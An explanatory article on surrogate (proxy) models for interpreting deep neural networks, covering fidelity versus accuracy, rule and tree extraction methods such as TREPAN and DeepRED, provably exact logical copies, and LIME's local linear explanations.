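# Proxy models for explaining deep neural networks

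## What is a proxy model, and why explain a network with one?

A proxy model, or surrogate model, is a simple model that researchers build to give the same outputs as a more complicated one, so they can study the simple model instead. In research on explaining artificial intelligence, the complicated model is usually a deep neural network. The proxy is something a person can read, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a short list of weighted factors. Researchers began extracting such models from small networks in the 1990s and have since built them for image classifiers, medical software and agents that play video games.

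A deep neural network computes a function that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, into output numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The next layer takes these outputs as inputs. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. The target network is the trained network whose decisions someone wants to explain.

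Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that listing all of a network's parameters and operations would explain it completely, but the list is too long for a person to work through. Their example, the image classifier ResNet, has about 5×10<sup>7</sup> learned parameters and performs about 10<sup>10</sup> arithmetic operations to classify a single image. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years. The language models studied in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) are larger, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Parameters are also hard to interpret individually, because a weight deep inside the network does not stand for something like "income" or "fur", and its effect depends on thousands of other weights.

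Gilpin and colleagues describe a conflict between making an explanation interpretable and making it complete. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system simply enough, and in familiar enough terms, for its reader to understand. It is complete to the degree that it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets the reader anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A proxy model falls somewhere between the full list of ResNet's operations, which is complete but unreadable, and a remark like "the picture had fur in it", which is readable but predicts very little. The other method they name for reducing the operations is a salience map, which highlights the parts of the input that mattered most to the output but, unlike a proxy, does not produce an answer itself.

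The few kinds of model considered readable are decision trees, rules and linear models, according to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018). A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above a threshold, until it reaches a label. Each path through the tree is equivalent to an if-then rule. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the products, so the sign and size of each product show in which direction and how strongly the feature pushed the output. Researchers usually measure the complexity of these models by the depth of the tree, the number of conditions in the rule or the number of nonzero weights. Guidotti and colleagues call this a rough approximation, and among the works they reviewed they found no real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

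Proxies are also simple only relative to the networks they explain. *CAML*, a network that assigns medical codes, has 6 million parameters. The proxy that *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes for it has 50,000, which is 120 times fewer but still more than anyone would read through. The proxy is easier to understand mostly because of its form, which lets a person examine its parts one at a time.

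### Fidelity and accuracy

Two scores are easy to confuse. The accuracy of a model is how often its outputs match the correct answers. The fidelity of a proxy is how closely its outputs match those of the target network on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues note that the calculation is the same in both cases, with the network's outputs taking the place of the correct answers. Write *f* for the target network, *g* for the proxy, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> for the inputs and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub> for the correct answers. When the outputs are class labels, both scores are simple shares:

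$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)=f(x_i)\}\qquad \text{accuracy of } g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)=y_i\}$$

The symbol **1** counts 1 when the equality in braces holds and 0 when it does not. Take ten invented loan applicants, of whom five go on to repay (R) and five to default (D):

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
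| Correct answer | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D |
| Target network | R | R | R | D | D | R | R | D | D | D |
| Proxy | R | R | D | D | D | R | R | D | D | D |

The proxy's label differs from the network's only for applicant 3, so its fidelity is 9/10. Its accuracy is only 5/10, partly because it repeats the network's mistakes on applicants 4 to 7, as a proxy should. A model that got all ten applicants right would have an accuracy of 10/10 but a fidelity of 6/10, so it would be a poor proxy for this network. However, if a proxy and a network give different labels in one case out of ten, their accuracies can differ by at most one in ten, so a close copy of a very accurate classifier must itself be fairly accurate.

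When the outputs are numbers, such as prices or probabilities, exact equality is too strict a test. Researchers then often use the coefficient of determination, R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

Here *f̄* is the average of the network's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, a proxy that always gives the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The same formula measures accuracy if the correct values replace the network's outputs.

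A proxy can score well on this scale and still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear proxy to the network's outputs. The proxy matched the network with an R² of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, while the proxy scored 0.67. An ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. Eshbaugh interprets this to mean that the proxy missed whatever made the network better than plain regression. This is only one small network on one dataset, but it is enough to show that a fidelity of 0.92 guarantees little about how well a proxy predicts the data.

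Some authors use "fidelity" in a more demanding sense. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement between an explanation and the mechanisms by which the model reached its prediction. Matching outputs do not establish this agreement, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. A proxy that also takes the same internal steps as its target is mechanistically faithful. Researchers have developed far fewer tests for this property than for matching outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and finds 34 that propose ways of comparing a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model, and 3 that propose ways of comparing their reasoning.

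Chlenski and colleagues measured how closely language models match in their answers and in their reasons for them. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed sentences from the prompt one at a time and recorded how far each removal shifted a model's answer. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the removals, so models could agree on an answer while relying on different sentences. Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models were right, and among questions that both answered correctly, the removal effects correlated more strongly than the answers. The models were also trained separately, and none was a simplified copy of another, so the figures do not carry over directly to a proxy fitted to its target. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that models with matching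 outputs also have matching reasons.

### What a proxy covers, and what it is built from

A global proxy has to match the target network over all the inputs the network is expected to receive, while a local proxy has to match it only near one chosen input. For a bank's loan network, a global proxy might be a decision tree that sorts every applicant. A local proxy might show only that existing debt weighed more than income for one rejected applicant and others much like her. Guidotti and colleagues treat explaining a model and explaining an outcome as separate problems. Both require the simple model to mimic the network, but solving the outcome problem doesn't require explaining the network's logic as a whole.

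Local and global proxies are also scored differently. For a local proxy, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) generates slightly altered copies of the chosen input, runs both models on them and computes R² on that small neighbourhood. This score doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the network on inputs further away. A global score is an average, so it can hide failures in a small group of inputs. For example, a proxy that matches the network on 95 per cent of all applicants could still fail on most applicants under 25, if they make up only a small share.

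Researchers turn to local proxies as networks grow. Schwalbe, in her section of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), observes that global surrogates become harder to understand as networks get larger and more complex. She also notes that work on local approximation has mostly settled for linear models, which are less expressive than rules. LIME, the best-known local method, fits a linear model.

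Methods for building proxies also differ in how much access to the network they need. Many treat it as a black box. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the outputs, and trains the simple model to predict those outputs rather than the true answers. TREPAN, an early method that extracts a decision tree, queries the network in this way. Researchers who work on rule extraction call this approach "pedagogical", according to Gilpin and colleagues. "Decompositional" methods use the network's internals instead. One of them, the KT method, goes through the neurons layer by layer, looks for a threshold at which each one switches on, and writes an if-then rule for it. This search takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for deep networks, although a later variant runs in polynomial time.

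Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that the black-box approach lets developers choose any model and any form of explanation, and compare quite different models in the same terms. However, Gilpin and colleagues place explanations that emulate a network's processing in a class that is admittedly not representative of the underlying decision process. A pedagogical proxy summarises how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, so any claim about the network's internal workings needs separate evidence.

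### Why researchers build them

People most often use a proxy to help decide whether to trust a network. A network can score well in testing for bad reasons. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises an object by the background or the lighting, because the training pictures happened to share them. Testing on the same kind of pictures will not reveal the fault, but a readable proxy might, if it gives a heavy weight to something irrelevant. More generally, for many real tasks, several models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*).

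Auditors also need to find out what a system does with its inputs, because a list of those inputs is not enough for an audit. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that had no information on ethnicity but inferred it from surnames and places of birth. The program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. It was not a deep network, and Guidotti and colleagues use the case partly to show that automated discrimination is older than black boxes. European data protection law adds to the pressure for explanations by giving people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagree about how far that claim extends.

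An outside auditor may have only a network's outputs to work with. Chlenski and colleagues note that most users reach the leading language models through interfaces that return text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. Methods that need a network's internals don't work through these interfaces. A black-box proxy needs only answers to queries, although what it reveals depends on which queries the auditor makes.

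Scientists have a different use for a proxy, because a network that predicts well may have learned a regularity they do not know about, and a proxy can express it in a form they can examine. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) counts proxy models among the ways to interpret a trained model, and treats explanation as a further step after interpretation. Eshbaugh's insurance result is a serious warning about this use. Someone who wants to know what drives medical costs, and who reads the answer off the linear proxy, would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the costs.

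Proxies can also be evaluated quantitatively, which may explain much of their appeal to researchers. Anyone can run a proxy, score its outputs against the network's, and measure its complexity. Gilpin and colleagues value this combination because researchers can plot a method's fidelity at each level of complexity, which is more precise than complaining that an explanation is too simple or too complicated. They argue that researchers should judge explanation methods by the whole curve, and warn that a simplified description can mislead users who cannot see its limits. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* concedes that a network that is harder to mimic might force a choice between a less restricted proxy and a less faithful one. It adds that if the proxy predicts nearly as well as the network, a sceptic might prefer to use the proxy instead.

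### Networks that choose actions

Some networks choose moves instead of labels. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and reward, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard terms. A state is the situation that the agent faces at one moment, such as the positions of Pac-Man, the food and the ghosts. An action is a move open to it, such as going north. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent expects after taking that action in that state:

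$$Q^{\pi}(a_t,s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\gamma^{\tau-t}r_{\tau}\;\middle|\;a_t,s_t,\pi\right]$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* and *s<sub>t</sub>* are the action and state at step *t*, *r<sub>τ</sub>* is the reward at step *τ*, *π* is the policy, *T* is the end of the game, and *γ* is the discount factor, at most 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose *γ* is 0.9. If going north earns Pac-Man 10 points at once and 10 more two steps later, the Q-value of going north is 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 18.1. If going west earns 10 points one step later and nothing else, the Q-value of going west is 9. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied use a network to estimate the Q-value of every action and then take the action with the highest value, which here is going north. A proxy for such an agent has to match the agent's choice of action, and its fidelity is the share of states in which it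 does. This also applies to the action reconstruction functions that Chen and colleagues introduced, which are modeled on LIME.

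## How is a whole network copied into a decision tree or a set of rules?

The first method for extracting rules from a neural network appeared in 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They found that work surged in the 1990s, then declined, and has recently revived. They tentatively attribute the decline to fading interest in neural networks. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, often with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the inputs and the outputs).

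The field still uses the taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). It compares methods by the form of their rules, their use of the network's internals, the range of networks they work on, the quality of the rules and the computing time. Later surveys mostly sort methods by their use of internals. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, decompositional methods write rules unit by unit, and eclectic methods examine the hidden units but write rules directly from inputs to outputs. One eclectic method, described in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), groups the hidden units into clusters and looks for rules that relate the inputs to the clusters.

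*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains that working unit by unit makes the search for rules much smaller. With *n* yes-or-no features, a rule can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3<sup>n</sup> possible rules. In a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's activation, so the search can drop one of the three options for each feature and consider only 2<sup>n</sup> rules. For 20 features, this cuts the number of candidates from about 3.5 billion to about one million.

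These methods assume that each unit is either on or off, but hidden units often take values in between. Networks also tend to spread one learned feature over several units, so a rule about a single unit may not mean much. The rule set grows with the number of units, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated than a smaller one.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), avoided these problems by ignoring the units. Their algorithm, TREPAN, first labels the training examples with the network's predictions. The network then serves as an oracle, returning a label for any input. TREPAN grows a tree from the top down. At each node it chooses a test, splits the examples by their results, and either ends each branch with a label or leaves it open for further growth.

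Ordinary tree learners, such as the widely used C4.5, also work this way, but they run short of data as the tree gets deeper. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets covers 303 heart patients. With a tenth held back for testing, about 273 remain, and four even splits leave only about 17 at each node. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose the test at each node. If too few training examples reach a node, it generates more and labels them using the network.

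The generated examples must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the node. Suppose only loan applicants with an income below 30,000 and debts above 10,000 reach a node. TREPAN draws an income and a debt within those limits, and values for the other features without such limits. It picks values at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. It draws each feature separately, so it can produce unlikely combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Craven's later version reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies from the training examples that reach the node, if these frequencies differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

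The tests can combine several conditions. An *m*-of-*n* test holds when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{steady job, no earlier default, savings above 5,000} holds for any applicant who meets at least two of the three. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five nodes to express the same test. To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's labels, then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, as long as the separation improves.

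Such a test makes it harder to generate examples, because there are several ways to satisfy it. In Craven's example, the path requires *x*<sub>1</sub> > 0.4 and at least one of "*x*<sub>1</sub> < 0.6" and "*x*<sub>2</sub> is true". He assumes that *x*<sub>1</sub> is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that *x*<sub>2</sub> is true half the time. Once *x*<sub>1</sub> is above 0.4, the two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN chooses one to enforce in proportion to these probabilities, so it picks the condition on *x*<sub>1</sub> with probability 2/5 and the one on *x*<sub>2</sub> with probability 3/5. It then draws the remaining values at random.

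A branch ends when the network gives nearly all the inputs that reach it the same label. Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the true share of the most common label at the node. TREPAN makes the node a leaf once it has enough examples to satisfy

$$\Pr(p_c<1-\epsilon)<\delta$$

Craven and Shavlik set both *ε* and *δ* to 0.05. If all the examples so far have the same label, the formula in Craven's thesis gives the number required as *z*²(1 − *ε*)/*ε*, where *z* is the cut-off on the normal curve that corresponds to *δ*. Here *z* is 1.645, so TREPAN needs 52 examples. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and these experiments allowed at most 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

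Because of this limit, the order of growth matters. TREPAN always expands the open node with the highest value of

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\left(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\right)$$

Here reach(*n*) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity(*n*) is the share of those inputs to which the current tree gives the network's label. The product estimates how much of the tree's disagreement with the network occurs at that node. TREPAN expands a node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5, which scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, before a node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9, which scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

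### How well the trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. The scores are percentages on test examples that neither the network nor TREPAN had used.

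| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer nodes, but the nodes were more complicated. When every condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter trees had 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's.

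On promoters, TREPAN's trees matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network. The task has two labels, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The figures therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in 5 to 6 per cent of test cases. In those cases, the tree would have misled anyone who used it to explain the network's decision.

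A tree copied from a network, without using the correct answers, can be more accurate than a tree trained on them. This is partly because TREPAN can generate as many labelled examples as it needs, so it has much better evidence for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. The labels also reflect what the network has learned, and on all four tasks the networks were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data. Craven says he chose tasks where this was true, because there is little reason to extract a tree from a network that does worse than an ordinary tree. The results therefore don't show that trees copied from networks are better in general.

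Craven's thesis repeats the experiment on six tasks, with a larger limit of 31 internal nodes and at least 10,000 examples for each decision. Fidelity ranged from 89.1 to 96.8 per cent. One of the targets was a set of 20 networks that together diagnosed telephone faults, and TREPAN's trees matched it 89.3 per cent of the time. In predicting which syllables to stress in English words, however, TREPAN was 83.9 per cent accurate, while a tree learner that also used *m*-of-*n* tests and learned directly from the data was 85.3 per cent accurate. Craven attributes the difference largely to the size limit. The new promoter trees also averaged 105.5 feature references, against 7.0 for C4.5, so they were probably much harder to read.

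Eshbaugh's linear proxy for insurance costs also did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A linear model has few weights to estimate and doesn't divide its data among branches, so extra examples probably help it less.

### What deeper networks changed

TREPAN can query a deep network as easily as a shallow one, but a deep network may compute a function that no small tree matches well. Decompositional methods must also carry the rules back through more layers when the network is deep. Zilke and colleagues did this in DeepRED, which extends CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer.

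DeepRED starts at the output. It builds a tree that predicts each label from the activations of the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.7 and unit 8 is below 0.2, then the applicant will repay". It then treats "unit 3 is above 0.7" as a new label and builds a tree that predicts it from the previous layer. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, then merges the results into rules that use only the inputs.

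Merging can make the rule set enormous. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that it replaces each condition in a rule with a set of rules about the previous layer. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and each condition can be replaced by three rules that also have two conditions each. Written out in full, the first substitution gives 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. The second gives 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules with eight conditions each, and the third gives 729 × 3⁸, or nearly 4.8 million. Many of these rules would be redundant or contradictory, but a program still has to find and remove them.

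According to Gilpin and colleagues, DeepRED tries to limit this growth by pruning unnecessary inputs and using C4.5 to keep the trees small. A later method, REM-D, substitutes rules earlier in the process and produces smaller rule sets with higher fidelity, but both methods take exponential time in the worst case. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) calls DeepRED unsuitable for tasks with many input features, such as image classification. It proposes a separate small tree for each hidden layer, linked to the image by a heatmap. This avoids the merging but no longer gives one set of rules from input to output.

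Another approach is to change the kind of tree. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes soft decision trees, which researchers can train by the same gradual adjustment of weights as a neural network. An ordinary tree sends each input down exactly one branch. A soft tree sends it down both, with a probability at each node such as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each input feature, and *b* is a constant. If the first node gives the left branch a probability of 0.8 and the next node gives its left branch 0.5, the leaf at the end has a weight of 0.4 in the tree's output. Researchers train such a tree by distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to a network's outputs. These outputs can be the network's probabilities as well as its final labels, so the tree can also learn which cases the network found close.

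Soft splits can follow slanted and curved boundaries that ordinary splits can only approximate in steps. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compared both kinds of tree as local proxies for networks of increasing depth. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers, while soft trees matched the deeper networks better. Depth is likely to be at least as much of a problem for a global tree, which has to match the network over a much wider range of inputs. However, soft trees are harder to read. A reader cannot follow a single path to the answer, and for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each node of the kind shown above has 784 weights.

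Researchers can also change the network instead of the tree. *NN2Rules* mentions tree regularisation, a form of training that favours networks that a small tree can approximate. It has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a finished network.

### A proxy for each of 8,922 medical codes

Tree size is less of a concern if the proxy is a linear model. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* describes a global linear proxy for DR-CAML, a network that takes hospital discharge summaries and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. Using a dataset of 47,724 summaries, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze fitted a separate linear regression for each code to predict the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability. The regressions used only the words in the summary as features and were trained without the correct codes.

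The proxy can look more or less faithful depending on the score used. The AUC measures how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, with 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Wood-Doughty and colleagues turned DR-CAML's outputs into yes-or-no predictions and tested how well the proxy ranked them. With all codes pooled, the AUC was 0.995. But the F1 score, which also depends on the cutoff between yes and no, was only 0.416 out of 1. They attribute low F1 scores partly to the proxy's outputs not being true probabilities.

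Comparing the models with the correct codes shows the same pattern. Averaged over codes, the AUC was 0.906 for DR-CAML, 0.901 for the proxy and 0.596 for a regression trained directly on the correct codes. But among the eight codes each model ranked highest for a patient, 70.1 per cent were correct for DR-CAML, 48.3 per cent for the proxy and 54.7 per cent for the direct regression. The proxy was good at ranking patients for a given code, but worse at ranking codes for a given patient. This makes sense because its thousands of regressions were fitted independently of each other. The proxy might help an auditor see which words raise the score for a code, but it is a poor guide to which codes the network will assign to a patient.

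Wood-Doughty and colleagues also compared the explanations themselves, using a classifier to label each one as informative or not. It classified 65 of the proxy's 99 explanations as informative, and 48 of DR-CAML's. This suggests that the proxy's explanations look sensible, but not that they describe how DR-CAML reached its answer. For a high-stakes prediction, the researchers suggest first checking that the proxy and the network agree on that case. This check is easy and would prevent the error in the promoter example, where a tree can seem to explain a decision that the network didn't make.

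### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods are designed to avoid the layer-by-layer substitution that made DeepRED impractical. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses one hidden layer and finds units that respond more strongly to one class than to the others. For each unit, it picks the threshold *t* with the highest purity. Purity is the share of inputs in the class that activate the unit to at least *t*, plus the share of other inputs that leave it below *t*. If 90 per cent of the inputs in the class and 80 per cent of the others fall on the right side of the threshold, the purity is 1.7 out of a possible 2. The units with the highest purity become yes-or-no conditions. NEUROLOGIC records which combinations of conditions occur for each class and uses a decision tree to shorten the list.

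These conditions still refer to hidden units, so NEUROLOGIC translates them into input features. For tables of data, it fits a small tree or formula that predicts when each condition holds. For text, it masks a keyword and checks whether the condition changes from true to false.

Geng and colleagues compared it with C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and with CGXPLAIN and ECLAIRE, which both extract rules layer by layer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* introduced ECLAIRE. The table gives the average fidelity in per cent on four small benchmarks, with the average number of clauses (groups of conditions joined by "and") in brackets.

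| Method | XOR | MB-ER | MB-HIST | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 53.0 (1.0) | 89.3 (21.8) | 89.3 (12.8) | 85.4 (57.8) |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4 (87.0) | 94.7 (48.3) | 89.4 (30.0) | 87.4 (392.2) |
| CGXPLAIN | 92.4 (3.6) | 94.7 (5.9) | 89.1 (5.2) | 91.5 (7.4) |
| NEUROLOGIC | 90.3 (10.8) | 92.7 (5.8) | 92.0 (3.6) | 90.8 (6.0) |

NEUROLOGIC had the highest fidelity only on MB-HIST. Its main advantages were speed and short clauses. On MAGIC it took 17 seconds, compared with 240 for ECLAIRE, and its clauses averaged 3.6 conditions. However, short rules about hidden units are useful only if their translation back to the inputs is accurate and understandable.

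C5.0's failure on XOR shows a weakness of learners that choose one test at a time. In an XOR problem, the label depends on whether two features differ, so neither feature is informative alone and testing either one appears useless. C5.0 stopped at a single clause and matched the network about as often as random guessing would. Vidal and Ferry point out that algorithms that search for the best whole tree could use a network's outputs as labels. These algorithms take more computation, but they can find two tests that are useful only together.

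*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. On five networks with one hidden layer, the rules were 92.6 to 94 per cent accurate, against 95.1 to 96.3 per cent for the networks. These accuracies set a lower limit on the rules' fidelity to the networks. If a network is right in 96.3 per cent of cases and its rules are right in 94 per cent of the same cases, both must be right, and so agree, in at least 90.3 per cent. The same experiments found that ECLAIRE's accuracy varied from 99.5 per cent on one part of the data to about 65 per cent on another, so a method can be unreliable even if its average accuracy is good.

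Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The largest that Geng and colleagues tried was DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer language model, which they used to classify the emotion in about 5,000 Twitter posts. They believe their method is the first to extract global rules from a transformer. But sorting short posts into four emotions is a much narrower task than writing text, and the rules extracted for it are not a proxy for a model that writes text.

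### Matching a sample and matching every input

All the fidelity scores above come from a limited number of test inputs, so even a perfect score leaves room for error. If a proxy matches its network on all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.3 per cent, since a proxy with that rate would match on all 1,000 about one time in 20. This estimate applies only to inputs of the kind tested, and the match may be worse on unfamiliar ones.

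Vidal and Ferry contrast such proxies with ones that provably give the same output as the original on every input. The best-known examples copy groups of decision trees rather than neural networks. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn any random forest, a large set of trees that vote on the answer, into a "born-again tree", the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer as the forest. Finding this tree is computationally hard, and so is checking whether a given tree always gives the same answer as a given forest.

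In 2025 Emine and colleagues used counterexamples to shrink a forest without changing any of its answers. Their algorithm proposes a smaller forest, searches for an input on which the two forests give different answers, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists. Two papers from 2026 reduce the work by guaranteeing equal answers only on plausible inputs, and one of them further limits the guarantee to inputs on which the original forest is confident. These guarantees are weaker than equality on every input but stronger than agreement on a sample of inputs.

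An ordinary decision tree usually cannot copy a neural network exactly. Suppose a network approves loans whenever income exceeds debt. Its boundary is a slanted line, and a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold can only approximate that line with a staircase. More steps improve the match, but no finite number makes it exact. Craven gives this as a reason to aim for a small tree with high fidelity instead of a perfect copy.

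Checking for exact equality is also difficult. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) considers the common ReLU design, in which hidden units output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two such networks compute the same function if they have one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for two or more layers. One input with different outputs proves that two networks differ, but no efficient algorithm can always determine whether such an input exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

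A researcher can avoid this check by building the copy in a way that guarantees it equals the network. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) extracts logical formulas from ReLU networks, so that two networks can be proved equivalent by transforming one formula into the other step by step. In Łukasiewicz logic, statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not *a*" has the value 1 − *a*, and one form of "*a* or *b*" has the value min(1, *a* + *b*). These operations can express the same kind of arithmetic as a ReLU network.

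Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, showed how to build such a copy efficiently for networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Earlier methods could produce copies that grew exponentially with the network. Preto and Finger first rescale each hidden unit so that its output also lies between 0 and 1. In their example, a unit computes (4/3)*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 4/3. They divide it by 4/3 to get *x*<sub>1</sub> − (3/4)*x*<sub>2</sub>, and multiply the corresponding weight in the next layer by 4/3 to compensate. They then write a small set of formulas for each unit and more formulas to connect the units. They prove that the result equals the network on every permitted input and that its size grows only polynomially with the network's.

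The proof assumes exact fractions, but Preto and Finger's program rounds the weights, so its copies may differ slightly from the original network. A more basic limitation is that the copy contains formulas for every unit, so for a large network it is hardly easier to read than the weights. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret large formulas. They see a more immediate use in formal verification, in which a program checks, for example, whether small changes to an input can change the network's output.

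## How does a simple model explain a single decision?

A readable proxy may match a whole network badly, but the network often behaves much more simply near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes altered copies of one input, runs the network on them, and fits a small linear model to the results.

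LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the superpixels in an image, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then makes copies of the input with some of the words deleted or some of the patches painted grey. A list of ones and zeros describes each copy, with 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is missing. The network receives the copy as an ordinary text or image, not the list.

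LIME chooses at random which parts to switch off, and records the network's probability for the class in question on each copy. It then gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *z* is the copy, *D* is a measure of distance, and *σ* is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If *σ* is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

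The last step is to find the linear model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the network and *z′* is the list of ones and zeros for copy *z*. The sum is the squared error of the proxy, weighted by closeness. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with at most *K* nonzero weights and to infinity for all others, so it works as a strict limit on length. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would take too long. LIME instead selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then refits the weights of the selected parts.

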